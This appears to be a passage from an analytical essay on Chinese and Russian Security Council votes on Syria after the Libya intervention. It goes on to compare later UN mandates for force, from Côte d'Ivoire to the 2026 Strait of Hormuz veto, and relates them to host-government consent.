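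The next veto, on 19 July 2012, concerned this mission. Five Western members wanted to extend it for 45 days and to demand, under Chapter VII, that the government withdraw its troops and heavy weapons from towns within ten days or face possible sanctions. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Draft Resolution on Syria* (2012) records eleven votes in favour and two against, with Pakistan and South Africa abstaining.

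Churkin said Russia could not accept a Chapter VII text that might open the way to sanctions and military intervention, and complained that the sponsors had again failed to rule out intervention. Britain's Lyall Grant called it "irrational" to see the draft as a back door to war. The Council often acts under Chapter VII without authorising force, and this draft threatened only sanctions. China's Li objected that the draft put pressure on only one side. In the UN's summary of the meeting, only Syria's ambassador mentioned Libya, which he listed among several countries that he said foreign powers had invaded. The next day the Council unanimously extended the observer mission for a final 30 days.

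On 22 May 2014, with more than 160,000 people dead, France asked the Council to refer the crimes of all sides in Syria to the International Criminal Court. Sixty-five states sponsored the draft and thirteen Council members voted for it, but China and Russia again used their vetoes.

Churkin raised Libya again at the UN Security Council's *7180th meeting* (2014). He said the Council's previous referral, in Resolution 1970, had "added fuel to the flames of conflict", and that the court had ignored the civilians killed by NATO's bombs. He also called the French draft an attempt to prepare for outside military intervention, which the French ambassador, Gérard Araud, dismissed as absurd. A referral gives a prosecutor jurisdiction but does not permit any state to attack. Russia could point out, however, that the Council had authorised force in Libya less than three weeks after the referral.

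China's deputy ambassador, Wang Min, cited respect for a state's judicial sovereignty, China's standing reservations about referrals, and the damage to peace talks in Geneva. He did not mention Libya. China had voted for the Libyan referral three years earlier, when it had the same reservations and was also not a member of the court, so its stated principles cannot explain why it changed its vote.

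### Fourteen more vetoes and the end of Assad

Between these vetoes, China and Russia allowed measures that Syria's government had accepted or could tolerate. In September 2013 the Council unanimously required Syria to give up its chemical weapons, which Assad had already agreed to do. In July 2014 the two states went further and voted to let UN aid convoys enter from neighbouring countries without Syria's consent.

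Russia began bombing Assad's opponents in September 2015, so some later drafts would have restrained its own air force. The table covers the vetoes after 2014, and Russia vetoed every draft in it. It draws on the lists in Security Council Report's *The Security Council Veto* (2018 and a later edition) and on Arab News' *Russia's 12 UN vetoes on Syria* (2018).

| Date | What the Council would have done | For, against, abstaining | China |
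|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2016 | Demanded an end to air strikes and military flights over Aleppo | 11-2-2 | Abstained |
| 5 December 2016 | Demanded a seven-day truce in Aleppo | 11-3-1 | Vetoed |
| 28 February 2017 | Imposed sanctions over chemical weapons | 9-3-3 | Vetoed |
| 12 April 2017 | Condemned a chemical attack and demanded cooperation with investigators | 10-2-3 | Abstained |
| 24 October 2017 | Renewed the inquiry into who had used chemical weapons | 11-2-2 | Abstained |
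| 16 November 2017 | Renewed the same inquiry | 11-2-2 | Abstained |
| 17 November 2017 | Renewed it for 30 days only | 12-2-1 | Abstained |
| 10 April 2018 | Set up a new inquiry into chemical attacks | 12-2-1 | Abstained |
| 19 September 2019 | Demanded a ceasefire in Idlib | 12-2-1 | Vetoed |
| 20 December 2019 | Renewed aid deliveries across the border | 13-2-0 | Vetoed |
| 7 July 2020 | Renewed aid deliveries across the border | 13-2-0 | Vetoed |
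| 10 July 2020 | Renewed aid deliveries across the border | 13-2-0 | Vetoed |
| 8 July 2022 | Renewed aid deliveries across the border | 13-1-1 | Abstained |
| 11 July 2023 | Renewed aid deliveries across the border | 13-1-1 | Abstained |
| **Total, with the four earlier vetoes** | | | **Russia 18, China 10** |

China had seldom used its veto before it began vetoing draft resolutions on Syria. *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2025) lists 18 Chinese vetoes between 1990 and September 2025, and more than half were on Syria. Russia cast 41 in the same period.

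Assad fell on 8 December 2024, when rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham took Damascus and he fled to Russia. Neither China nor Russia vetoed a draft on Syria during the following year. In November 2025 the Council lifted its sanctions on the rebels' leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, who had become Syria's president. Fourteen members, including Russia, voted in favour. Only China abstained, because it thought the text did too little about foreign fighters in Syria, who include Uyghur militants. Russia had shielded Assad for thirteen years, but after his fall it dealt with the people who had overthrown him and hoped to keep its military bases on the Syrian coast.

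### States that shared the complaint and voted yes

Like China and Russia, South Africa thought NATO had abused its authority in Libya. It had voted for Resolution 1973, but in October 2011 it abstained on the draft resolution on Syria. Its ambassador, Baso Sangqu, told the Security Council that states had gone far beyond earlier mandates, that the Council should not be part of a hidden agenda for regime change in Syria, and that the draft's sponsors had rejected language against military intervention. South Africa had no naval base in Syria and no ally in Damascus, so its abstention is good evidence that governments other than Russia's were seriously concerned about repeating what happened in Libya.

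In February 2012 South Africa and India both voted for the Arab League draft. India's ambassador, Hardeep Singh Puri, noted that the text "expressly rules out any measures under Article 42". If Russia had objected only because it feared another Libya, that clause should have led it to at least abstain.

India and South Africa are an imperfect comparison because they could vote yes to please the Arab League, knowing that a Russian veto would probably stop the resolution anyway, while Russia and China had to decide whether it would pass. Russia and China also saw a danger in the draft's support for a political transition, which the clause on force did not address. Even so, India and South Africa had the same grievance and accepted the same safeguard, which suggests that Russia and China had further reasons to refuse.

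South Africa abstained again in July 2012, when the sponsors moved to Chapter VII. Its representative objected that the draft set out consequences for the government but none for armed groups that kept fighting. India voted in favour. The two countries had drawn a similar lesson from Libya but disagreed about how much pressure on Assad was acceptable.

The Syria drafts would have been hard to interpret as permission for war. In Libya the coalition had a broad authorisation to use force and argued about its limits. The Syria drafts contained no such authorisation, and the February 2012 draft included a clause to the contrary. Russia's better argument was that a first resolution prepares the way for a second. The Council had gone from imposing sanctions on Libya to authorising force in nineteen days, and Western governments could have cited Syria's failure to comply as a reason to go further.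 But the second step would have needed another vote, which Russia could have vetoed. If Western states were ready to attack without authorisation, as they had in Kosovo, vetoing a condemnation would not have stopped them either.

### Myanmar and Zimbabwe, before Libya

China and Russia had jointly vetoed similar drafts before the 2011 Libya intervention. In January 2007 they blocked an American and British draft that called on Myanmar's military government to free political prisoners, stop attacking civilians in ethnic minority areas and begin talks on democracy. In July 2008, after a violent presidential election in Zimbabwe, they blocked a draft that would have imposed an arms embargo on the country and sanctions on Robert Mugabe and thirteen other officials. Both drafts received nine votes in favour.

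On both occasions China and Russia argued that a domestic crisis did not threaten international peace, so the Council had no grounds to act. *Reading the Veto on Syria*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, says the vetoes saved "traditional allies" and notes that in October 2011 the two countries blocked a weaker text than the one they had let through on Libya.

If China and Russia usually vetoed criticism of a government's conduct at home, as these cases suggest, then their votes on Libya were the exception that needs explaining, and their Syria vetoes were a return to normal. The circumstances of early 2011 were certainly unusual, since Libya's own diplomats and the Arab League had both turned against Qadhafi. Syria's ambassador stayed loyal to Assad, and in October 2011 the Arab League had not yet asked the Council to act. The first Syria veto might therefore have been predictable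 even without knowing about NATO's campaign in Libya.

The older pattern fits the second Syria veto, in February 2012, less well. Regional organisations had not fully backed action on Myanmar or Zimbabwe, but the Arab League was pleading for a resolution on Syria, and its secretary-general and Qatar's prime minister had come to New York to ask for one. In March 2011 a request from the League had helped persuade China and Russia to abstain on Libya. Eleven months later its request did not stop them from vetoing, even though this one did not involve force. Disappointment over how NATO had used the League's earlier request is a plausible explanation for the change.

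### Russia's other reasons

Russia had closer ties to Syria than to Libya. Syria had been Moscow's main Arab partner since Soviet times and bought most of its weapons from Russia. It also hosted a small naval supply station at Tartus, the only Russian naval facility in the Mediterranean. Simon Adams, who headed the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, had such ties in mind on the night of the first veto. He said in the Centre's *China/Russia Veto A Victory For ‘Impunity, Inaction And Injustice’* (2011) that "sectional political interests and convenient alliances" should not hold up action against crimes against humanity.

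Arms sales alone are a poor explanation for Russia's vetoes on Syria. Russia had sold weapons to Qadhafi too, yet it voted for the arms embargo on Libya in February 2011. The head of its state arms corporation said the embargo had cost Russia about $4 billion in business. Russia's naval facility at Tartus, in Syria, was too small in 2011 to justify years of diplomatic isolation, although it grew into a major base after Russia entered the war.

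In International Affairs in 2013, Roy Allison, a specialist in Russian foreign policy, looked beyond contracts and bases to the Russian leadership's concern with political order at home. Russian leaders disliked the idea that crowds with foreign support could bring down a government, and they feared that an Islamist victory in Syria would encourage militants in the North Caucasus. On this account, Libya mattered as a vivid example of what Putin already feared. This account also helps to explain why Russian officials spoke so much about regime change, even when the draft resolution in front of them concerned investigators or aid.

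Derek Averre and Lance Davies, writing in the same journal in 2015, gave Russia's stated principles more credit. They saw a real disagreement about who may judge a government's legitimacy and whether outside pressure produces order or chaos, and they warned against treating the Russian argument as merely a cover for Russia's interests. The two views overlap a good deal, since a government may sincerely believe that foreign-backed revolutions end in disaster and also find that belief useful when an ally is in trouble.

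If anger over Libya was the main cause of the vetoes, Russia should have hardened its position after March 2011, cited Libya in its explanations, and softened its position when sponsors offered guarantees against force. The first two happened. The strongest evidence is that President Medvedev defended the Libya abstention in March, then used Libya to justify a veto in October. This also makes it harder to attribute the change to Putin's return to the presidency alone, since he did not return until May 2012. Putin's influence cannot be ruled out, though, because ten days before the October veto Medvedev had announced that he would step aside so that Putin could run.

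But Russia rejected the February draft despite its clause on Article 42, and Churkin moved on to other objections. Russia later blocked chemical weapons inquiries that clearly posed no risk of invasion. In November 2017 it even refused to extend the existing inquiry by 30 days.

Russia's stake in Assad's survival explains this record better. As this explanation predicts, Russia resisted almost any text that would have weakened him, whatever guarantees came with it, but accepted measures that he had accepted, such as the observers and the surrender of his chemical weapons. It also became more obstructive once its own forces were fighting for him. The exception is its 2014 vote for aid convoys, which Assad's government had opposed, though Russia later spent several years trying to narrow that permission. The explanation predicts Russia's abstention on Libya only if Russia cared much less about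 Qadhafi than about Assad, and the evidence suggests that it did.

Libya may have turned a Russian abstention into a veto in October 2011, but it explains the later votes less and less well. Nobody can prove that it caused even the October veto. Between the votes on Libya and those on Syria, Russia acquired a grievance and also faced a crisis in a country that mattered more to it, and no vote separates the effects of the two. Russia's internal deliberations are not public, and speeches in the Council show which reasons a government wanted others to hear.

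Researchers who have studied the whole deadlock divide along similar lines. Justin Morris argued in International Affairs in 2013 that the overthrow of Qadhafi had damaged R2P and hardened opposition to it over Syria, and suggested that R2P would be better off without its military element. In 2012, Jess Gifkins treated the fallout from Libya as one of several things that divided Council members over Syria. Alex Bellamy gave Libya the least weight, arguing in International Politics in 2014 that people had exaggerated its effect, since China and Russia had other reasons to oppose action on Syria and the Council went on invoking R2P elsewhere. For Russia, the votes from February 2012 onwards support Bellamy's view. Morris is more persuasive about the autumn of 2011, when Brazil, India and South Africa were still holding back as well.

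### Why China joined in

Material interests do not explain China's Syria vetoes well. China bought little from Syria and had no base there. It had far more at stake in Libya, where many of its citizens had worked, yet it let the war there go ahead. If commercial interests had decided its votes, China would likely have been more willing to use its veto for Qadhafi than for Assad.

Chinese diplomats did not name Libya when explaining any of the four vetoes from 2011 to 2014. They talked instead about pressure on one party, imposed solutions and the unity of the Council, the issues that had troubled Beijing most over Libya. But two days after the February 2012 veto, a commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, cited Libya as a negative example and accused NATO of abusing the Council's resolution to help one side in a war.

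Courtney Fung's theory is that China gives way when Western powers and the developing world want the same thing. This easily fits October 2011, when Brazil, India and South Africa all abstained, so a Chinese veto did not set Beijing against the whole developing world. February 2012 is harder to explain, since China still voted no even though the Western powers, the Arab League, India and South Africa were on the same side. Syria's own government and Russia both objected, which may have given China enough cover. In a 2018 article in The China Quarterly, Fung argued that China also used the Syrian crisis to try to separate intervention from regime change, so that the Council could deal with a conflict without deciding who should govern the country. That motive gives Libya a real role, because intervention and regime change had become most closely linked there.

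China's relationship with Russia also matters. China cast ten vetoes on Syria, each alongside Russia. Russia's veto alone would have defeated each draft, so China's votes did not change the results, and they lost it more goodwill among Arab governments than abstaining would have. China presumably wanted something from voting no, such as Russian support on other questions or a share in setting the precedent, but it did not specify what in its public explanations.

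China abstained on eight of the eighteen drafts, so it was not simply copying Russia. Most of those eight concerned chemical weapons, where China was willing to let Russia block investigations and condemnations alone. But it vetoed chemical weapons sanctions in February 2017, which fits its long-standing dislike of coercive measures. Other choices are harder to explain by any principle. China abstained in October 2016 on a draft to stop flights over Aleppo, then vetoed a seven-day truce there two months later. It vetoed renewals of the aid convoys in 2019 and 2020 and abstained on similar drafts in 2022 and 2023.

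Libya is a better explanation for China's early vetoes than for Russia's, mainly because China had fewer other reasons to cast them. The clearest sign is that China abstained in March 2011 after a regional request for action, but vetoed in February 2012 despite another. Russia also moved from abstaining to vetoing between those votes, so China may have learned from Libya, followed Russia, or both. Later votes on the aid convoys offer a partial test. When Russia abstained on renewals in December 2017, December 2018 and January 2020, China could have blocked them alone but also abstained. This fits the idea that China would not veto without Russia, but those votes came years later and concerned aid, so they cannot show how much Libya influenced China in 2012.

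### Western governments and the Libyan excuse

The vetoes were also convenient for governments that did not want to fight in Syria. NATO's secretary-general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, ruled out intervening there on 31 October 2011, the day the alliance's operation in Libya ended. In March 2012 President Obama said that in Libya the United States had had a UN mandate, the region's full cooperation and a campaign it could finish quickly, and that Syria was much more complicated. By then he could point to Russian and Chinese vetoes of two draft resolutions on Syria, but neither draft would have authorized force.

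Critics of Western policy argue that both sides used Libya as an excuse. Russia cited it to justify refusing even a condemnation. Western governments first used the success of the Libyan campaign to show how different Syria was, and later used its aftermath to show what happens when outsiders remove a dictator. Meanwhile, they could blame the deadlock on the vetoes. The way they handled the votes offers some evidence for this. Araud said in July 2012 that the sponsors had pressed for a vote knowing that the vetoes would come. In 2014 the US ambassador, Samantha Power, said that Assad's victims deserved to have each Council member "counted and held to account".

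The two positions were still not equivalent. The sponsors asked for monitors, sanctions, prosecutions and aid, and several of those might have helped without air strikes. Russia blocked these measures while arming the Syrian government, and later fought for it. Western governments also had good military reasons for caution, since Syria had stronger air defences than Libya, a more divided opposition and allies willing to fight for its government. But the vetoes did not prevent a Libya-style intervention, because no Council member proposed one in 2011 or 2012.

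In August 2013, after a chemical attack killed hundreds of people outside Damascus, Britain came closest to asking the Security Council to authorise force in Syria. It drafted a resolution authorising "all necessary measures" to protect civilians from chemical weapons and showed it to the other permanent members. China and Russia were clearly not going to accept it. The next day the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against supporting military action, and Obama, who had been preparing strikes, decided to ask Congress first. Within two weeks Russia had proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Britain never put its draft to a vote.

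## What force have China and Russia allowed the Council to authorise since Libya?

The Council has continued to authorise force to protect people since Libya. Thirteen days after the vote on Resolution 1973, China and Russia voted for another protective mandate, in Côte d'Ivoire. They have since voted for or declined to veto the use of force in several other African countries, Haiti and Gaza. In nearly all these cases, the UN-recognised authorities had agreed to the troops. Since March 2011, neither China nor Russia has voted for force against a functioning government that refused it.

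### Côte d'Ivoire, March 2011

Laurent Gbagbo lost Côte d'Ivoire's presidential election in November 2010 to Alassane Ouattara but refused to leave office. The UN certified Ouattara's victory, and the African Union and the West African regional organisation, ECOWAS, recognised it. Gbagbo still commanded most of the army, and he ordered the UN peacekeepers, who had been in the country since 2004, to leave. They stayed with Ouattara's agreement.

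On 30 March 2011 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1975. It urged Gbagbo to step aside, imposed sanctions on him and four associates, and restated that the peacekeepers could use "all necessary means" to protect civilians, including by preventing the use of heavy weapons against them. They could do so only within their capabilities and areas of deployment, and their mandate ran until the end of June. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, said that peacekeepers should remain neutral and avoid becoming a party to the conflict.

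Five days later, UN and French helicopters attacked Gbagbo's heavy weapons, including some at the presidential palace and residence. Ouattara's fighters captured him on 11 April. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, questioned whether the attacks were legal, since the peacekeepers were supposed to stay neutral.

In Côte d'Ivoire, China and Russia came closer than at any other time since Libya to voting for force against people who held power. Gbagbo controlled a working army and much of the capital. But both states had accepted Ouattara as the lawful president, so in their view the government had consented. Qadhafi had no rival with that status when the Council adopted Resolution 1973.

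### Armed groups in Mali, Congo and the Central African Republic

Between 2012 and 2014, China and Russia voted for five mandates in these three countries, all aimed at helping a government. Brockmeier et al. note that the Council had never before authorised force so often in so short a period for peace operations that involved protecting civilians.

In Mali, Islamist groups had seized the north. The government asked for help, and ECOWAS and the African Union offered troops. On 20 December 2012, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2085, which authorised an African-led force for one year to help Mali retake the north and protect its people. The Council named al-Qaeda's North African branch among the groups concerned and asked for reports every 60 days. It also asked the Secretary-General to confirm, before any offensive began, that the Council was satisfied with the plans. This requirement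 was a much tighter check than anything in Resolution 1973. But the Islamists advanced in January 2013, Mali asked France to intervene, and French forces attacked before the African mission was ready.

China and Russia accepted the French operation in Mali, and in April 2013 they voted to replace the African mission there with UN peacekeepers. China sent about 400 of them. But Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained that peacekeeping was shifting towards force and that an exception was becoming standard practice.

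The Democratic Republic of the Congo had prompted part of that complaint. In November 2012 the M23 rebel group captured the eastern city of Goma while UN peacekeepers stood by. Neighbouring states proposed a combat force, and the Congolese government agreed. On 28 March 2013 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2098, which added an "intervention brigade" to the existing UN mission, with orders to neutralise armed groups. The resolution listed several groups, set a one-year limit and said the brigade was exceptional and created "without creating a precedent". China stressed the same point when it explained its vote, and cited the wishes of Congo and other African states.

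In the Central African Republic, rebels had overthrown the president in March 2013, and Muslim and Christian militias were killing civilians. The transitional authorities asked for foreign troops. Resolution 2127, in December 2013, authorised an African Union force for a year and allowed French troops to support it. Resolution 2149, in April 2014, set up a UN mission to take over from the African Union force that September. China and Russia voted for both resolutions, which passed unanimously. The Council limited both mandates to about a year and required regular reports, but it did not name the enemies either force was to fight.

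The host government's consent still mattered after troops had arrived. China and Russia abstained on renewals of the Central African mission in 2021 and 2022, complaining that the drafters had paid too little attention to the government's views. Russia had its own reason to support that government, which by then employed Russian mercenaries. In June 2023, Mali's military rulers told the UN to leave, and the Council unanimously ended the mission within two weeks, although Mali was still at war.

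### When South Sudan refused

In South Sudan, China and Russia had to decide whether to let the Council authorise a force that the government objected to. In July 2016 fighting between the president's troops and his deputy's killed hundreds of people in the capital, Juba, including two Chinese peacekeepers. East African governments proposed adding a regional force of 4,000 to the UN mission already there, and the African Union agreed.

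In August the Council adopted Resolution 2304 by eleven votes to none, with China, Egypt, Russia and Venezuela abstaining. The new troops could use all necessary means against anyone preparing to attack civilians or the UN, which could include government soldiers. South Sudan's ambassador told the Council that it was acting without his government's consent. China and Russia gave the lack of consent as a main reason for abstaining.

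Neither China nor Russia used its veto, so the Council authorised protective force over a government's objection, as it had in Libya. But the two situations were very different. South Sudan had already accepted a UN mission, the Council asked for continued talks about consent, and the government consented three weeks later. The troops then arrived slowly, on terms the government largely controlled.

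### Haiti: a request from a weak government

In October 2022 Haiti's prime minister, Ariel Henry, asked for foreign troops to help the police against gangs that controlled most of the capital. On 2 October 2023 the Council adopted Resolution 2699 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. It authorised a Kenyan-led mission for twelve months. The Caribbean Community supported the mission. The Council required the mission's leaders to explain their goals, rules of engagement and planned end state before they deployed in full.

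Henry had consented, but he was unelected. He had taken office after President Jovenel Moïse was assassinated in 2021, and Haiti had no elected national officials left. China argued that outside help would have little lasting effect without a legitimate and accountable government. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said he had no objection in principle, but that sending an armed force to a country was an extreme measure, even at the country's request. He complained that nobody had answered Russia's questions about how the mission would use force and when it would leave. Churkin had made almost the same complaint on the night of the Libya vote.

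In September 2024, China and Russia voted to renew the mission after the sponsors dropped language about turning it into a UN peacekeeping operation. They abstained again a year later, when the United States and Panama proposed replacing it with a larger Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people. Resolution 2793 passed on 30 September 2025 by twelve votes to none, with Pakistan also abstaining. The new force could attack gangs without waiting for the Haitian police. Nebenzia objected that the mandate set almost no limit on the use of force against anyone others chose to call a gang member. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, doubted that answering violence with violence would bring peace.

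The Council extended this force on 29 September 2026, with the same twelve votes and the same three abstentions. Xinhua's *UN Security Council extends mandate of Haiti Gang Suppression Force* (2026) reports that the new mandate lasts only until 31 March 2027, and that the Council noted a July agreement in which the Haitian government confirmed the force's legal status. Europa Press' *El Consejo de Seguridad prorroga seis meses la misión contra las pandillas* (2026) reports that Haiti wanted more resources for the force, while the abstainers objected to a response that dealt almost entirely with security.

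Two weeks later China voted to renew the arms embargo, travel bans and asset freezes on Haiti, and only Russia abstained (Xinhua, *UN Security Council renews Haiti sanctions regime*, 2026). China was therefore willing to put pressure on the gangs but not to endorse the soldiers fighting them. Its reluctance may also stem partly from Haiti's recognition of Taiwan, although Haiti already recognised Taiwan when China voted for the mission in 2024.

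### Gaza: consent from an authority that was not in control

On 17 November 2025 the Council adopted Resolution 2803 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining again. It endorsed President Trump's plan for Gaza and authorised an International Stabilization Force, which may use all necessary measures for tasks that include disarming Palestinian armed groups. The authorisation runs until the end of 2027. A new Board of Peace, which Trump chairs, must report to the Council every six months.

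The Palestinian Authority, which most UN members treat as the government of Palestine, welcomed the resolution, and Israel accepted it. Hamas, which had governed Gaza since 2007 and still ran the areas that Israeli troops did not hold, rejected it and refused to let foreigners disarm it. As in Côte d'Ivoire, the recognised authority had agreed to force that those who controlled territory opposed.

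Nebenzia said the Council was handing Gaza to two bodies while knowing almost nothing about how they would work. Fu complained that the text was vague and that Palestinians were barely visible in it. Both said they had held back from a veto partly because the Palestinian Authority and several Arab and Muslim governments supported the plan. Russia had circulated a rival draft but did not put it to a vote. As with Libya, regional support persuaded the two states to abstain on a mandate whose limits they considered unclear, but in Gaza they could also point to the consent of a government.

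### Russia's veto on Sudan

Russia also applied the consent argument to a draft that would not have authorised force. Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces had been at war since April 2023. In November 2024 Britain and Sierra Leone proposed a resolution demanding that both sides stop fighting and protect civilians, and asking the Secretary-General to propose a way of checking whether they kept earlier promises. On 18 November fourteen members, including China, voted in favour and only Russia voted against.

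Dmitry Polyanskiy, Russia's deputy ambassador, argued that Sudan's government alone was responsible for protecting Sudanese civilians and deciding whether to invite foreign troops, and that the draft misrepresented this. The army-led government welcomed the veto. Russia had been seeking a naval base on the Sudanese coast, which gave it a reason beyond principle to please that government.

China voted for the cautious draft on protecting civilians in Sudan that Russia vetoed as too intrusive. China has usually cared about consent at least as much as Russia has, yet it saw no threat to Sudan's sovereignty in this text. Its vote is a further sign that the two do not always interpret the same wording in the same way.

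### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

China and Russia's clearest refusal since the Syria vetoes concerned shipping. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran struck neighbouring states and ships and restricted passage through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the oil the world consumes. In March the Council adopted Resolution 2817, which condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours. China and Russia abstained.

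Bahrain then proposed a resolution on the strait, on behalf of five Gulf states and Jordan. Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026) describes how six revisions gradually removed the force from it:

- 21 March: The first draft invoked Chapter VII and authorised states to use "all necessary means" in and around the strait to keep it open. The authority would have lasted until the Council decided otherwise.
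- Third revision: Bahrain removed the reference to Chapter VII but kept the authorisation and the finding that Iran's actions threatened international peace.
- Fourth revision: Bahrain confined the authorisation to the strait and adjacent waters and added a time limit of at least six months.
- Next compromise: At France's suggestion, states could use only "all defensive means necessary".
- 6 April: The final draft contained no authorisation. It strongly encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts, such as escorting merchant ships.

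China, Russia and France, all permanent members, opposed approving force in the earlier drafts, according to PBS's *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait*. France wanted a narrower text, and its suggestions shaped the final one, but China and Russia urged Bahrain to drop the initiative altogether.

On 7 April eleven members voted for the final draft. Colombia and Pakistan abstained, and China and Russia vetoed it. In *Explanation of vote by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia after the UNSC Vote*, Nebenzia argued that even with Chapter VII deleted, states acting in bad faith could still treat the text as permission to attack. He pointed out that the sponsors had told escorts to obey the laws of war, which would be unnecessary unless the sponsors expected fighting. He also objected that the countries bordering the strait had not all consented.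 He reminded the Council of Resolution 1973 and said that trust in states that hid behind "noble pretexts and vague language" had run out in 2011.

China also made the comparison. Fu (2026), in *Explanation of Vote by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu*, said that the Council had "lessons to learn from issues such as Libya and the Red Sea" and should not provide "the legal veneer for unauthorized military operations". Fu was more open about the grievance than Li had been soon after the intervention, when Chinese ambassadors explained their early vetoes on Syria without naming Libya.

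Events in the Red Sea help to explain why both states feared a text that did not authorise force. In January 2024 they abstained on Resolution 2722, which condemned attacks on ships by Yemen's Houthi movement and noted that states had a right to defend their vessels. American and British forces began bombing Houthi targets in Yemen about a day later, citing self-defence, although the Council had not authorised strikes there. In April 2026 President Trump was threatening to destroy Iran if it did not reopen the strait, and the Lowy Institute thought such threats had added to China's worry about how others might use the text.

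The objection is weaker as a reading of the text, because the final draft encouraged escorts, which is far less than permitting attacks on Iranian territory, and the sponsors had added a clause to prevent it from setting a precedent elsewhere. Nebenzia himself said that states needed no resolution to protect their ships, because Article 51 already allowed self-defence. If he was right, the draft would have added little legal power, but it could have provided political cover, including the Council's finding that Iran was a threat to international peace.

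Both states had other reasons to refuse. Iran was a partner of both. They also blamed the war on the United States and Israel, whose attacks the draft did not mention. Iran's ambassador said the draft would "punish the victim", UN News (2026) reports. China depended heavily on Gulf oil and wanted the strait open, but Iran was still letting through ships it considered non-hostile, so a veto may have harmed China less.

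The General Assembly debates every veto, and on 16 April Kuwait spoke for the draft's sponsors. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026), its representative said that closing international sea routes affected the entire world, and cited an estimate that continued disruption could push up to 45 million more people into acute food insecurity. China and Russia, which had spoken before Kuwait, said that their vetoes had helped to make a ceasefire possible. The United States and Iran had announced one shortly after the vote, but the timing does not show that the vetoes caused it. Neither China nor Russia treated worldwide harm as a reason to relax its objections to force.

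Bahrain and the United States circulated another draft on 7 May. It demanded that Iran stop attacking ships and included provisions on mines, illegal tolls and a humanitarian corridor (United Nations, 2026). On 15 May, Fu said that passing a resolution at that stage would not help. Nobody had asked for a vote by then, according to Internazionale's *China’s U.N. ambassador criticizes US Hormuz resolution* (2026).

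### Which features go with a yes

The table lists ten of the main decisions. China and Russia voted the same way on each. The only draft that failed is in the last row. Its final version encouraged naval escorts without authorising force.

| Case | China and Russia | Consent | Regional backing | Named targets | Time limit | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Côte d'Ivoire, March 2011 | Yes | From the president the UN recognised | ECOWAS, African Union | Heavy weapons | Three months | Urgent updates |
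| Mali, December 2012 | Yes | Requested | ECOWAS, African Union | Islamist groups | One year | Every 60 days |
| DR Congo, March 2013 | Yes | Given | Neighbouring states | Listed armed groups | One year | Regular |
| Central African Republic, December 2013 | Yes | Requested | African Union | None | One year | Regular |
| Central African Republic, April 2014 | Yes | Requested | African Union | None | About one year | Regular |
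| South Sudan, August 2016 | Abstained | Refused, then given | East African states, African Union | Anyone preparing attacks | Four months | After 30 days |
| Haiti, October 2023 | Abstained | Requested by an unelected government | Caribbean Community | Gangs | One year | Regular |
| Haiti, September 2025 | Abstained | Given by an unelected government | Caribbean Community | Gangs | One year | Regular |
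| Gaza, November 2025 | Abstained | From the Palestinian Authority; Hamas refused | Several Arab states | Armed groups | To end of 2027 | Every six months |
| Strait of Hormuz, April 2026 | Vetoed | Iran refused | Five Gulf states, Jordan | Attacks on ships | None | Monthly, on Iran's attacks |

The votes divide most clearly by whether a government consented. All five yes votes came after a government that China and Russia recognised had agreed. The abstentions came when a government objected at first, had a weak claim to speak for the country, or did not control the territory. The veto came when the state most affected refused outright.

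Every case had some regional backing, so that does not distinguish the mandates China and Russia voted for from those they declined to support. Nor does naming targets, since they voted for the Central African Republic mandate, which named none, and declined to support the Haiti mandate, which named the gangs. Time limits and reporting requirements are almost as common in the mandates they declined to support as in those they voted for. Only the Hormuz draft lacked an end date, and China and Russia had objected even to an earlier version in which Bahrain offered a time limit. The reports required by that draft would have covered Iran's attacks rather than the escorts' conduct, so they would not have answered the complaint about accountability in Libya.

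Ten cases are too few to prove a rule, and AFP's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026) notes that the Council rarely authorises states to use force. The features also overlap, because regional organisations tend to support what the government concerned wants. All five yes votes in the table date from 2011 to 2014, before or just after Russia seized Crimea. The United States drafted or co-drafted four of the five later texts, so worsening relations with Washington could explain some of the abstentions.

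But bad relations cannot explain everything. China and Russia voted for the Haiti mission in 2024. Xinhua's *UN Security Council renews authorization of EU-led stabilization force in Bosnia* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Council unanimously renewed the EU-led force and the NATO presence in Bosnia for twelve months, and again let states use all necessary measures to defend them. Both Bosnian missions rest on the 1995 Dayton peace agreement, which Bosnia signed. China and Russia may therefore vote to authorise force even when NATO is involved, if the local government has accepted its involvement.

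China and Russia already preferred host-government consent before the Libya intervention. In August 2006 the Council authorised a UN force to protect civilians in Darfur, in western Sudan, and invited Sudan's government to consent. China and Russia abstained because Sudan had not agreed. Sudan refused, and the force never deployed in that form. Bodur Ün and Kelleci (2023), in *The Responsibility to Protect (R2P) in Libya and Syria*, cite Alex Bellamy's finding that earlier mandates for Haiti, Congo and Côte d'Ivoire had the host government's consent, and that Libya was the first time the Council authorised intervention against a ruling government to protect its citizens.

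Libya was therefore a single exception, not the end of a practice of authorising force against governments that kill their own people. China and Russia allowed it by abstaining. Their conduct since shows that they did not want to repeat it, but sponsors of draft resolutions have rarely asked them to. Governments seldom put forward drafts that they expect to fail, so the voting record omits any proposals that the prospect of a veto discouraged.

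### More mentions of R2P, but of which part?

Counts of R2P language seem to suggest the opposite. Before the Libyan crisis, the Council had referred to R2P in only four resolutions, three in 2006 and one in 2009. By 2020, it had done so in more than eighty resolutions and presidential statements, according to Gareth Evans, whom Bodur Ün and Kelleci quote. The two counts do not cover exactly the same documents, but the increase is far too large for that to matter.

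Most of the later references remind a government of its own duty to protect its population, a duty China and Russia have always accepted. Many appear in mandates for peacekeepers deployed with that government's consent. The Council renews these mandates every year and often keeps the wording, so a phrase settled long ago can add a new reference each year. Other references appear in resolutions on general subjects, such as preventing genocide or controlling small arms, which do not deploy troops.

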